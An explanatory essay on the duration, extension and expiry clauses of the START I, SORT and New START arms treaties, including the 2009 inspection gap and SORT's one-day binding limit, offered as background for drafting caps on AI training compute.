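# Treaty duration and extension clauses: START I, SORT, the 2021 extension of New START, and what they imply for caps on AI

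## How arms treaties end, and what an extension clause changes

Strategic arms control treaties set numerical limits on the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union). A short clause near the end of each treaty fixes how long it lasts and whether the two governments may extend it. Three have taken effect since the end of the Cold War: START I, signed in 1991; the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, known as SORT or the Moscow Treaty; and New START, signed in 2010. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that this left the two countries with no legally binding limits on deploying such weapons. Neither government had withdrawn; the treaty expired because its text allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used.

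### What the treaties limit, and how each side checks

The weapons in question, called strategic offensive arms, are long-range nuclear missiles, their launchers, heavy bombers and the warheads they carry. The missiles are based in silos, on mobile land launchers or in submarines. When SORT went to the Senate in 2002, a U.S. Department of State analysis explained that the term had traditionally meant only delivery vehicles and launchers, and that the treaty's title avoided it because SORT dealt with warheads.

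Central limits are a treaty's main numerical ceilings. New START had three, in Article II of the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010): 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), the limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of spare launchers with which it could suddenly "break out" of the treaty.

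A treaty's warhead limit is hard to interpret without its counting rules. New START counted the warheads mounted on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried. START I's limit of 6,000 warheads is therefore not directly comparable to New START's 1,550. Governments that extend a treaty extend its counting rules along with its limits.

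How much a country can rely on a limit on its rival's arsenal depends largely on how well it can check compliance. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. New START therefore required each side to declare the number, type and location of its forces in a database and to notify the other of changes. Each side could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to protect sensitive details. The host could not know in advance which missile they would choose, so loading extra warheads risked detection.

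These data also affect how many weapons each military asks for. Michael Elliott represented the chairman of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations. In *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), a set of interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he argued that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen from a narrow figure to a range, and that commanders who face a range will probably ask for more weapons. That is a forecast, and it will take years of military budgets to test it. The ceilings and the inspections are in the same treaty, however, so they end on the same day.

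### Expiry, supersession, withdrawal, suspension

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets the general rules for ending treaties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so between Washington and Moscow it serves mainly as a guide to customary law. Under Article 54, a treaty ends as its own provisions specify, or at any time if all the parties consent.

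When a treaty's term (the time it stays in force) runs out, the treaty lapses without either side having to decide anything. Article 70 of the convention then releases both sides from any further duty to perform, but it does not affect the legal position they created by performing earlier. Neither side has to rebuild missiles it scrapped under the treaty, though the treaty no longer prevents it from building new ones.

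Supersession occurs when a later treaty replaces an earlier one before the earlier one's term is up. The convention has a rule for deciding whether a later treaty on the same subject was meant to replace an earlier one, but careful drafters state this explicitly. For example, Article XIV of New START ended SORT on the day New START entered into force.

Withdrawal is one party's lawful exit after notice, and it ends a two-party treaty. New START allowed a party to withdraw if it judged that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. That party had to state what the events were, and the treaty would end three months after the other side received the notice. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* sets the same test but requires six months' notice. SORT required three months' notice and no reason, which the State Department recommended to the Senate as more flexible. Read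 strictly, a fifteen-year treaty with a six-month exit guarantees only six months at a time. The long term makes leaving early politically harder, because a government must publicly claim an emergency to do so but can let a treaty expire without saying anything.

Suspension means one party stops performing obligations while the treaty remains in force. The convention allows it when the treaty provides for it, when all parties consent, when the other side has committed a material breach, and in a few rarer cases. During a suspension, the parties must not do anything that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. START I had a narrow provision of this kind. A party carrying out an operational dispersal of its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers could suspend inspections and most notifications until a few days after the dispersal ended.

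New START's articles contain nothing similar. When Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, its foreign ministry accused the United States of serious violations, and Washington replied that the accusation gave no valid legal basis for suspension, according to *New START Treaty*, a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia promised to observe the central limits but stopped data exchanges and consultations, according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the U.S. Congress. The United States then withheld its own data and inspections, and for three years the limits remained without the treaty's means of checking them.

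Governments can also keep limits in place without a treaty by making a political commitment, a promise that is not legally binding and needs no ratification. The Congressional Research Service has noted that such a commitment might need no action by the Senate, which is much of its appeal. Russia proposed one in September 2025, under which both sides would observe the central limits for a year after New START ended. The United States did not respond. The proposal would have preserved the numerical limits but not the inspections, unless the parties agreed to more.

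### An invented treaty

Suppose two states sign a treaty that enters into force on 1 January 2031. It runs for twelve years and gives each side eight years to come down to 1,000 deployed warheads. The term lasts until 1 January 2043, but the ceiling of 1,000 applies only from 1 January 2039. The binding period, when the final limits apply, is the last four years of the term. Before 2039 either side may lawfully deploy more than 1,000 warheads, subject to any interim ceilings. START I had interim ceilings, but SORT did not.

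If T is the term, R the time allowed for reductions and E the length of any extension, the binding period is

T + E − R

which here, with no extension, is 12 + 0 − 8 = 4 years. An extension of four years lengthens the term by a third and doubles the binding period, because all of the added time falls after the cuts. This is why the last few years of a treaty of this type matter more than their share of the calendar suggests. A drafter who sets R equal to T, as SORT's drafters did, gets a binding period of practically nothing unless the parties extend.

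The length of the binding period also depends on whether the treaty's term runs from entry into force or ends on a fixed date. Suppose ratification stalls and the treaty enters into force two years late, on 1 January 2033. If the term runs from entry into force, every date moves two years later and the binding period is still four years. If the text instead sets the end at 1 January 2043 and still allows eight years for the cuts, the binding period shrinks to two years. START I had an even longer delay, entering into force more than three years after it was signed.

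If the two governments are at odds as the end date approaches, the treaty's default determines what happens if they agree on nothing. Under the kind of clause found in all three real treaties, the invented treaty lapses, and in January 2043 either state may deploy a 1,001st warhead without giving notice or reasons. The drafters could instead have had the treaty continue for another four years unless one side objects by 1 January 2042. Either state could still end the limits alone, but it would have to act by a known date and take the blame. When the default is lapse, a change of government or a quarrel over something else can end a treaty that both sides would on balance have kept.

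An extension clause lets the parties prolong a treaty unchanged without making a new one. Much of its value is that it can spare a government from seeking domestic approval again. The United States ratified New START only after more than 20 Senate hearings and a vote of 71 to 26. Because the treaty already provided for an extension, President Biden could agree to one in 2021 without asking the Senate again, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains. Russia's parliament, by contrast, had to pass a law. An extension clause does not make a treaty easier to amend. Under Article XV, an amendment to New START would have had to enter into force by the same procedure as the treaty itself, which meant ratification by both sides.

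### Two ways to design the end

Extension-based continuity means extending existing limits while the parties seek a successor treaty. Inspections and data exchange continue during the talks, so each side still has information about the other's forces, and a failed round does no immediate harm. But an extension also keeps the old scope. By 2019 American officials were complaining that New START did not cover Russia's new kinds of strategic weapon or its shorter-range ones, and that China, whose arsenal was growing, was not a party. An extension would not change any of this.

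The alternative is a fixed renegotiation point, a date set in advance on which limits end or must be decided again. A drafter might want one because they doubt that today's ceilings will suit the forces of ten years from now, or because they suspect that governments revise nothing without a deadline. Before 2021, some American analysts argued along these lines for letting New START lapse, partly to free the United States from its obligations and partly because they believed that Russia's interest in limiting American forces would give Washington leverage over a replacement. Supporters of extension answered that most of the new Russian systems would not enter service until the late 2020s, so the limits could be extended first and widened to cover them later.

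The disagreement is about how a deadline affects bargaining. A deadline gives one government leverage only if the other fears the treaty's lapse more and believes the first would let it happen. If both governments are willing to go without the limits, or each expects the other to give way, the limits lapse. The case for extension has a weakness too, since a government content with the existing terms has little reason to negotiate while it can count on another extension.

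In practice the designs overlap. Some participants in the same debate proposed extending New START for less than the full five years, which would have kept the limits and inspections while maintaining some pressure on Moscow. The number of extensions allowed also matters. START I permitted any number of successive five-year extensions, so its parties could in principle have kept extending it indefinitely. New START permitted only one extension of up to five years, so once the parties had used all five years, the new end date was fixed.

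Four questions show where a given treaty stands:

- How long is the term?
- When do the final limits bind?
- What happens if nobody acts?
- Whose consent does prolonging need?

For the invented treaty the answers are twelve years, 1 January 2039, lapse, and both governments together with whatever legislatures their constitutions bring in.

The dates of the real treaties below come from NTI's *START I* for START I, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* for SORT, and the Arms Control Association for New START. The text of New START establishes that SORT ended in 2011, although the Research Service's 2022 report on New START gives SORT's original end date, 2012.

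| Treaty | Signed | In force | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 (expired) |
| SORT | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011 (superseded by New START) |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 (expired after one extension) |

A compute cap limits the number of computing operations used to train an AI model or the computing capacity an actor may hold. Anyone drafting one has to answer the same four questions, and these treaties show what different answers led to.

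## START I (1991): fifteen years, an unused extension option and a fourteen-month gap

The parties to START I never used its extension clause. The treaty lapsed in December 2009, eight months after the American and Russian presidents decided to negotiate a replacement, and New START took effect fourteen months later. During those fourteen months, neither country could inspect the other's missiles.

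### Article XVII, phrase by phrase

Article XVII of START I, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, provides that the treaty "shall remain in force for 15 years" from its entry into force, defined as the day the governments exchange their instruments of ratification. They did so on 5 December 1994, so the term ended at midnight between 4 and 5 December 2009.

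The same sentence makes an exception if the treaty is "superseded earlier by a subsequent agreement" on reducing and limiting strategic offensive arms. A successor treaty would therefore end START I without a separate notice or vote. The wording was broad enough that SORT might have ended START I by accident. SORT's drafters removed the doubt by writing that START remained in force, as Amy Woolf of the Congressional Research Service points out in *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2010).

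The article also required the parties to meet at least a year before the fifteen years were up, by 5 December 2008, "to consider whether this Treaty will be extended". It set no deadline for the decision, so the option to extend stayed open until the treaty's final day.

The treaty continues for five years if "the Parties so decide" and otherwise lapses. The extension clause does not provide for a shorter period. It requires only a decision and does not mention ratification, whereas Article XVIII puts any amendment through the same procedure as the treaty itself. By 2009 the treaty had five parties, because the Soviet Union had collapsed within months of signing and a 1992 protocol had added Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine alongside Russia and the United States. Those three states had since given up the nuclear weapons on their territory, but an extension still needed their agreement. Woolf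 concluded that a stopgap of perhaps two years would have counted as an amendment, which all five legislatures would have had to approve.

START I could be extended "for successive five-year periods", so four extensions would have kept its 1991 limits in force until December 2029. A new treaty would also have superseded START I during any of these periods, so an extension agreed in 2009 would have ended on the day a new treaty took effect, even if that was only months later.

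Under the article's last provision, a government that came to regret an extension could still have withdrawn on six months' notice. But it would have had to claim publicly that something like the presence of foreign monitors at a missile factory threatened its supreme interests.

### Eight years at the final limits

START I phased in its cuts over seven years, and each ceiling applied from its deadline onwards.

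| Deadline | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads on them | Warheads on missiles alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 5 December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 5 December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

In September 1990 each side had more than 10,000 warheads by START's counting rules, so even the 1997 ceilings required real cuts. The final ceilings applied for the last eight of the treaty's fifteen years, from December 2001 to December 2009. One extension would have kept them in force for thirteen years.

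### Why neither government wanted five more years

Washington and Moscow began discussing what should follow START I in September 2006. Russia wanted a new formal treaty of similar size and complexity, but the Bush administration did not. One of its officials said the United States had "no appetite for those big, giant documents", and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, argued in 2008 that relations with Russia no longer needed the expensive limits and inspections of the Soviet period. Neither government wanted to extend START I as it stood.

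Russia complained mostly that the treaty restricted its forces more than American ones. The most concrete case was the RS-24 missile. Under START I, a modified missile kept the warhead number of the original type unless it differed enough to count as a new type. The RS-24 was a variant of a single-warhead missile and did not differ enough, so Russia could have deployed it with only one warhead. Russia wanted it to carry three and, according to press reports that Woolf cites, planned to deploy it as soon as the treaty expired. An extension could have delayed that until December 2014.

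*Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021) reports that the Russian military had similar objections to rules that limited tests of its Topol-M missile and the number of warheads on a submarine missile. It also gives the reasons of Anatoly Antonov, who led the Russian delegation in the New START talks. He thought that the United States had broken the link between limits on offensive and defensive weapons by leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, that START's ceilings no longer matched military reality, and that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine no longer had any reason to take part.

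Another Russian grievance was the monitoring at Votkinsk, a plant about 600 miles east of Moscow that assembles Russia's land-based long-range missiles. START I let American inspectors stay at the plant's gates permanently and count the missiles that came out. Russia had a matching right at a plant in Magna, Utah, but had stopped using it, partly because the United States no longer built such missiles, so only Russian production was still monitored.

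Russia also objected to sharing telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The other side can use this data to work out how much weight the missile can lift and how many warheads it releases. START I banned encrypting telemetry and required the parties to exchange recordings of it. Russia was developing new missiles and the United States was not, so these duties fell mainly on Russia. The United States was testing missile-defence interceptors, but START I did not require it to share that data, as Collina explains in *START Stalls; Talks Continue*.

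The United States also had reasons to let START I expire. The Navy complained that a Russian request to inspect warheads on a submarine could mean bringing the boat into port and disrupting its maintenance. The Pentagon used retired missiles as targets in missile-defence tests, and because START I still covered them, it had to give Russia data that might reveal something about the interceptors. Some officials also worried that the treaty would hinder plans to put conventional warheads on long-range missiles. American intelligence officials were less eager to see the treaty end, and reportedly warned that without its monitoring they could not judge with confidence whether Russia was complying with SORT, which had no inspections of its own.

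Both governments wanted to keep some monitoring but could not agree on its legal form. Moscow insisted on a binding treaty, partly because Russian law reportedly did not allow foreigners into sensitive military sites without one. The Bush administration preferred voluntary visits. In October 2008 it offered a short binding treaty that repeated SORT's limits, with an informal arrangement for visits attached and no monitoring at Votkinsk. Russia rejected this as too weak. From 13 to 21 November 2008, two weeks before the deadline, the five parties held the meeting that Article XVII required and left the question to the incoming Obama administration.

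On 1 April 2009, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, the Russian president, declared in the White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States of America and Russia Regarding Negotiations* (2009) that START I had fulfilled its purpose, that both sides had reached its ceilings long ago, and that they would negotiate further reductions. The decision did not rule out an extension in the meantime, but it left the negotiators, who first met in Rome on 24 April, little more than seven months before the expiry of a treaty that had taken seven years to negotiate.

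### The lapse of December 2009

By November it was clear that the new treaty would not be ready, and the negotiators spent weeks on a binding "bridging mechanism" to keep some verification going. The Washington Times (2009) reported that they did not finish it in time either. On 4 December the presidents instead promised "to continue to work together in the spirit of the START Treaty" (White House, *Joint Statement … on the Expiration of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, 2009).

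Robert Gibbs, the White House spokesman, told reporters that existing arrangements would continue, and *START pact to be extended indefinitely as talks continue* (2009), on the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's site, therefore reported that the treaty would remain in force. The parties had not extended it, which Article XVII allowed only by a decision of the parties and for five years at a time. Obama administration officials acknowledged that START was no longer legally binding. When the limits of an earlier agreement, SALT I, expired in 1977, both governments announced that they would keep to them. The two governments' 2009 statement did not promise to keep to START's numerical limits.

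Monitoring stopped, although many observers had taken "the spirit of the START Treaty" to mean that some of it would continue. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia* (2010) that the last American inspector had to leave Russia by midnight on 4 December. Almost a year later, the United States had received no data on Russian strategic forces and had inspected none of their bases.

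The monitors at Votkinsk were already packing up. On 20 October American and Russian officials had signed documents setting out how the monitoring would end, and congressional officials complained that they had not been told. The Obama administration told Congress that it had "got stuck" with a Bush-era deal. Paula DeSutter, who had handled verification at the State Department under Bush, replied that she had sent Moscow a proposal but had not concluded an agreement, so Obama's negotiators could have changed it.

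Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, tried to preserve legal protections for inspectors after START expired on 5 December 2009. Under the inspection protocol, visiting inspectors had privileges and immunities that would lapse with the treaty. Lugar explained his bill a month before expiry in a floor speech, *START Treaty Inspections Legislation* (2009). The bill, the U.S. Congress' *START I Treaty Inspections and Monitoring Protocol Continuation Act of 2009* (2009), authorised the president to grant Russian officials the same protections after the treaty expired. In a newspaper article, Lugar (2009) stressed that the United States would not have to admit Russian teams unless Moscow reciprocated, and that the authority would expire in mid-2010.

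The administration answered that it did not need a law and would prepare a transition document itself. The Senate placed the bill on its calendar on 20 November and never passed it, according to LegiScan's *START I Treaty Inspections and Monitoring Protocol Continuation Act of 2009* (2009). An American statute could have protected Russian inspectors in the United States, but it could not have opened Russian bases to American inspectors if Russian law required a treaty.

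Most people expected a short gap. Arms Control Wonk's *Lugar on START Verification* (2009), a post on a specialist blog, predicted that the new treaty would be ratified in the spring of 2010. The presidents missed their target of the end of 2009 and signed New START on 8 April 2010. The Senate approved it on 22 December and the Russian parliament in late January, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Inspections did not resume at once. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Next for New START*, Gottemoeller expected the first inspectors about 60 days after both countries had ratified, so the break in inspections lasted closer to sixteen months.

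### What the two sides could not check

During START's fifteen years, inspectors from each country visited the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases, test ranges and storage sites, as Gottemoeller recalled in the Arms Control Association's *New START*. When the treaty lapsed, both sides lost these visits, along with the regular exchange of data, notices of missile movements between sites, and telemetry. The United States also lost its count of new missiles at Votkinsk and its right to ask Russia to park mobile launchers in the open, where satellites could see them. Russia's main loss was probably the chance to check how many warheads American missiles carried. The United States had removed warheads from some of its missiles, and Russia had long worried that the Americans could quickly put them back.

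Satellites kept working after START expired, but the treaty's ban on hiding forces from them had lapsed, along with its compliance commission. The Moscow Times (2010) wrote that, according to a July 2010 State Department report, Russia had kept to START's central limits throughout, but several long-standing compliance issues were unresolved when the treaty expired. Gottemoeller called these issues minor and technical, and both governments kept the details confidential.

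There is no sign that either side went above the old ceilings during the gap, and neither had much reason to. In the last data exchange, in July 2009, Russia had 3,897 warheads on 809 missiles and bombers by START's rules, far below the limits of 6,000 and 1,600, and it was retiring old missiles faster than it replaced them. The United States reported 5,916 warheads on 1,188 missiles and bombers, only 84 warheads below the limit, but that total included warheads attributed to empty silos, converted submarine tubes and retired bombers, which still counted because the United States had not destroyed them in the way START prescribed. Its own count for SORT was 2,126 deployed warheads.

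START I's rules on missile types mattered more than its ceilings. Once it lapsed, no treaty stopped Russia from deploying the RS-24 with three warheads.

### Was the gap harmless?

Some experts saw little danger at the time. Linton Brooks, an ambassador who helped negotiate START I, called the gap a "complication" but could think of four or five lawful ways to bridge it, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told The Washington Times that the world would not end on 5 December. They were largely right, because both governments wanted a successor and got one, and both were cutting their forces anyway. But the governments adopted none of Brooks's options, and the gap lasted much longer than expected.

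Gottemoeller was more pessimistic. In September 2010 The Moscow Times (2010) reported her warning that without the new treaty, American knowledge of Russian forces would erode substantially, raising the risk of misunderstanding. She repeated the warning that December in *Remarks at New START Treaty Discussion at the Brookings Institution* (2010). She was trying to win votes for ratification. Missile forces change slowly, so the 2009 data were probably still a fair guide a year later, though they would have been a poor one after five years.

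The gap could easily have lasted that long, because it would end only if the Senate approved the new treaty. In December 2009, before the presidents had signed it, 41 senators wrote to Obama that further cuts would not serve American security without a large programme to modernise the nuclear arsenal. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can always block one. The gap was harmless partly because the Senate approved New START, which would have failed if seven of the 71 senators who voted for it had voted against it.

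A short extension might not have avoided the risk. Article XVII did not offer one, so extending the treaty by two years would have required an amendment. Five legislatures would have had to approve it, which might well have taken as long as ratifying the successor. Woolf thought the Senate might accept such an amendment but doubted that Russia's parliament would.

The parties could have extended START I for a full five years in 2009. Under the supersession rule, the extension would have ended when New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, and inspections would have continued until then. But nobody could promise Russia in 2009 that a new treaty would arrive. Without one, Russia would have faced five more years of monitors at Votkinsk and a single-warhead RS-24, which is enough to explain why it did not want an extension.

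Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican, argued in the Senate in November 2009 that the United States should have taken the five-year extension anyway, saying that a simple extension would have served the country very well, according to the Congressional Record. He thought the approaching deadline put more pressure on Washington than on Moscow, because the Russians could see that Obama would be embarrassed to collect his Nobel Peace Prize in December without a treaty. Obama did collect the prize without one.

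Kyl may still have been right that Russia gained from the lapse. American negotiators had begun by asking to keep permanent monitoring of missile production in the new treaty. After 4 December Russia no longer had to allow it, and New START did not include it. But the Bush administration had already offered in 2008 to give up monitoring at Votkinsk, so the United States may have lost little through the lapse that it had not already conceded.

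## SORT (2002): a limit due on the treaty's last day

When START I lapsed in December 2009, the United States and Russia still had a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in force: SORT, which George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed in Moscow in 2002. But SORT did not yet cap either arsenal, because its only limit was not due until 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was to expire.

### Two clauses and one date

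SORT has five short articles. Under Article I, in the U.S. Department of State text, each side must cut its strategic nuclear warheads to a total of no more than 1,700 to 2,200 "by December 31, 2012". The range came from Bush's announcement in November 2001 that the United States would cut its warheads to a level between those figures over the next decade, and in practice the upper figure was the limit. Article IV provides that the treaty "shall remain in force until December 31, 2012", unless the parties extend it or a later agreement supersedes it first.

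The table sets out the warhead ceilings under both treaties if the parties neither extended nor replaced them.

| Dates | SORT | START I |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2003 to 4 December 2009 | none | 6,000, by START's counting rules |
| 5 December 2009 to 30 December 2012 | none | expired |
| 31 December 2012 | 2,200 | expired |
| From 1 January 2013 | expired | expired |

Until its last day, SORT let each side deploy any number of warheads. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that either side could also stop its reductions or reverse them for a time. A government still adding warheads in 2011 would have given its rival good reason to doubt that it meant to comply, but it would not have broken the treaty. A 2,201st warhead would have been a breach only on 31 December 2012, because the limit took effect that day and the treaty expired at the end of it.

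The Arms Control Association called the expiry date "the only day on which the cuts must be in effect". The limit may not have applied even then, because the text does not settle whether a treaty in force "until" 31 December still applies on that day. Ratification took about a year, which cut the treaty's term to nine years and seven months but did not shorten the time the limit was binding, which was already at most a day.

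### How the treaty came to be so loose

According to the Research Service, Russia got the binding form it wanted in the negotiations and the United States got the content it wanted. Bush had planned to cut American forces without any agreement, and said in November 2001 that a handshake would be enough. Putin wanted a binding treaty on the START model, with counting rules, verification and a limit of 1,500 warheads. Secretary of State Colin Powell favoured a binding document because it would help Putin with his critics at home. Pentagon officials opposed one because they wanted to be free to increase American forces as well as reduce them.

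In March 2002 Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the White House that an agreement with significant obligations on deployed warheads would have to come to the Senate as a treaty. The administration conceded the point in May, by which time the text no longer threatened its plans. Bush wrote in his letter sending the treaty to the Senate, included in the White House's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), that he and Putin wanted a document that would outlast both their presidencies. The treaty was set to do so, but its first limit would not apply until nearly four years after the latest date Bush could leave office.

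The withdrawal clause required three months' notice but no reason. American negotiators had wanted a looser clause, with only 45 days' notice and a right to exceed the limit for a short time without withdrawing if international circumstances warranted it. Dropping both requests made little practical difference, because the treaty had no interim ceilings. Either side could exceed 2,200 warheads until the final day, and could have avoided the limit on that day too by giving notice before the end of September 2012.

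SORT could be extended "by agreement of the Parties" for any length of time, and unlike START I, it did not require a meeting to consider extension. The administration told the Senate that an extension would not need its approval, because the treaty already authorised it. Extension could have done more for SORT than for START I, because five extra years would have lengthened SORT's binding period from a day to five years.

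SORT also did not define the warheads it limited. The United States counted only "operationally deployed" warheads, meaning those on missiles in their launchers and those kept at bomber bases, except for a few spares. It left out submarines in overhaul, and it expected to have two of those at any time. The Research Service estimated that the Pentagon's planned force would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads under START's rules. Russia never stated conclusively how it would count its own warheads.

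Neither side had to destroy the warheads it removed or the missiles that had carried them. Boese (2002) reported in *Senate Reviews U.S.-Russian Nuclear Reductions Treaty* that the administration planned to keep up to 2,400 of the removed warheads ready to go back into service within weeks, months or at most three years. Returning all of them to a force at the treaty's ceiling would have brought it to 4,600 warheads. Powell reminded the senators that earlier treaties had not required the destruction of warheads either. Russian critics complained that Russia would scrap its old missiles for lack of money while the United States kept both the warheads and the means to deliver them.

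### Inspections that would end three years too soon

SORT had no inspections or data exchanges of its own. Article II recorded that START I remained in force in accordance with its terms, and the two presidents declared separately that START's verification would be the foundation for confidence in further reductions. But under those terms START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, three years and 26 days before SORT's limit fell due. Neither side would have had a right to inspect anything on the one day when a warhead count would have had legal consequences. A single five-year extension of START I, to December 2014, would have closed this gap.

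Even while START I was in force, its inspections were poorly suited to verifying SORT. Inspectors checked that a missile carried no more warheads than START attributed to its type. If the database listed eight for a type and the owner had reduced each missile to four, an inspection could confirm that there were no more than eight, but might not establish that there were four. SORT, as the Americans applied it, limited the actual number of warheads. In his written testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), Powell conceded that START's provisions were designed for different counting rules, though he expected them to keep adding to what Washington knew. He had also reported to Congress, as American law required, that SORT was not constructed to be verifiable. He believed a partnership with Russia did not require a verifiable treaty.

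The administration gave two accounts of how this came about. Powell testified that it had not sought new verification measures. Eight days later Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told senators that it had raised verification repeatedly and dropped the subject for lack of time. The Research Service's history is closer to Rumsfeld's account. It says the Americans suggested fuller exchanges of information and new kinds of inspection, the Russians wanted a more formal system, and the two sides put the matter off until after the signing.

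They did not return to it until 2006, when START I's expiry was approaching. The commission that SORT set up was supposed to meet twice a year but rarely did, as the treaty had so few rules that there was little to discuss. The State Department's view of START's usefulness also shifted. In its 2005 report on SORT, the department described the data from START inspections as "important". In 2006 it described them as merely "additional", when the Bush administration was resisting Russia's calls for a detailed successor to START.

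### "We were going to do anyway"

At the first hearing, on 9 July 2002, Biden, who chaired the committee, observed that the treaty would expire on the first day its requirement took effect and asked, "how binding will it be in practice?" He also asked about the consequences of having no timetable before then. Other senators raised the lack of verification and the warheads in storage. John Kerry told Powell that there was "a certain fiction" in the reductions, and Powell agreed that the treaty would allow each side to have as many warheads as it wanted.

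In his prepared answer on the date, Powell wrote that ten years would give both sides time to make the cuts in a sound and sustainable way, since the United States had to deactivate its 50 ten-warhead Peacekeeper missiles, withdraw four Trident submarines from nuclear service and then find further cuts. Much could also change in ten years, he added, and the parties could extend the treaty whenever they both wished. This explains why the deadline was distant, but not why the treaty had to end on that date, which was the question he had set himself. A treaty with the same ten years for reductions and a fifteen-year term would have required nothing more of the Pentagon before 2013.

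In his oral testimony, Powell was more relaxed about the deadline. He thought the two sides would probably reach their final numbers early and might then find it useful to extend the treaty, so he "would not focus so much on that particular day". He also argued that the limit would not cause the reductions. The Pentagon had worked out how many warheads the country needed, Bush had told Putin that the United States would go to that number whether or not Russia followed, and the treaty required what "we were going to do anyway". Powell thought the treaty offered some predictability and a better view of what Russia was doing, since Congress and the press already made American plans public.

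Rumsfeld and the military witnesses saw the treaty's looseness as an advantage. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, singled out flexibility as its great merit. Rumsfeld argued that deployed warheads might prove unreliable and need replacing, and that the world might change so much that the United States would have to build up again. Some Democrats asked what change could require that, when no country except Russia had anywhere near 1,700 warheads. Rumsfeld agreed that the number was "a lot" but said that a force of that size reassured allies who might otherwise build their own weapons and discouraged other nuclear powers from trying to catch up.

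These two defences are hard to reconcile. If both countries were certain to cut, a ceiling lasting several years would not have constrained them. If the United States might need to rebuild, the cuts were not certain, and the ceiling's end date mattered. The administration wanted credit for a binding limit without being bound by one, and choosing 31 December 2012 for both clauses came close to achieving that.

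Richard Lugar, who became the committee's chairman in January 2003, defended the treaty against those who thought it had too little substance. He argued that a more demanding treaty would have taken years to negotiate and might have failed because of its own demands. He worried more about whether Russia could meet the deadline. Much of the money for dismantling its missiles came from the American programme that he and Senator Sam Nunn had founded, and Congress's annual conditions had stalled new projects for months. If that happened every year, he warned, the work could take twenty years instead of ten.

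The committee approved the treaty on 5 February 2003 by 19 votes to none, with two binding conditions on the president and six declarations that were not binding. Several of them were attempts to supply from the American side what the treaty lacked:

- In place of interim ceilings, the president had to report every year on both countries' force levels and planned reductions.
- The same report had to cover the status of any plan to extend START's verification beyond December 2009, so the senators had plainly noticed the mismatch of dates.
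- One declaration encouraged the president to complete the American cuts before 31 December 2012 if he could.
- Another urged him to consult the Senate before acting on the withdrawal clause or the clause on extension and replacement.

According to the Acronym Institute's *US Senate Foreign Relations Committee Approves Moscow Treaty, February 5*, Lugar's office explained the last of these as a response to senators' concerns about withdrawal. None of this changed either country's obligations to the other. Finishing the reductions early would have kept warhead numbers low for longer, but either government could still have raised them again until the final day.

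Dianne Feinstein of California and other senators offered amendments on the floor, according to the Congressional Record. Lugar and Biden opposed every one, and none passed. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) records a 95–0 vote for the treaty on 6 March, with five senators not voting. Republicans liked the freedom the treaty left to the Pentagon, and Democrats hoped it was a first step towards deeper cuts. Russia's lower house put off its vote when the United States invaded Iraq that month, and approved the treaty on 14 May.

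### A limit that never applied

Powell was right that the cuts would come early. By mid-2009 the State Department reported 2,126 operationally deployed American warheads, compared with the 5,000 to 6,000 he had given as the starting level for the two countries. The United States was under the ceiling about three and a half years before the deadline. If the treaty had set the deadline at mid-2009 and kept the same expiry date, the limit would have been binding for three and a half years without disturbing American plans.

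The public record is thinner for Russia because it had not settled on a way of counting warheads. The State Department judged that Russia, too, was on course to finish well before 2012, and the Research Service's projections support that judgment. Money constrained Russia more than SORT did. Even if Russia had built thirty new missiles a year with three warheads on each, it would have had only 2,064 warheads. With ten single-warhead missiles a year, it would have had about 1,624.

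The missing binding period did no visible harm because both governments were already cutting their arsenals, which is much the same reason the lapse of START I did none. That is weak evidence for the design. SORT would have been tested only if one side had decided to stop or reverse its cuts, and it offered the other side very little protection, with no inspections after 2009, no ceiling before the last day of 2012 and an exit at three months' notice. The Pentagon's early resistance to any binding text suggests that officials expected even a loose treaty to carry some political weight, but since neither side tried to reverse its cuts, nobody can say how much.

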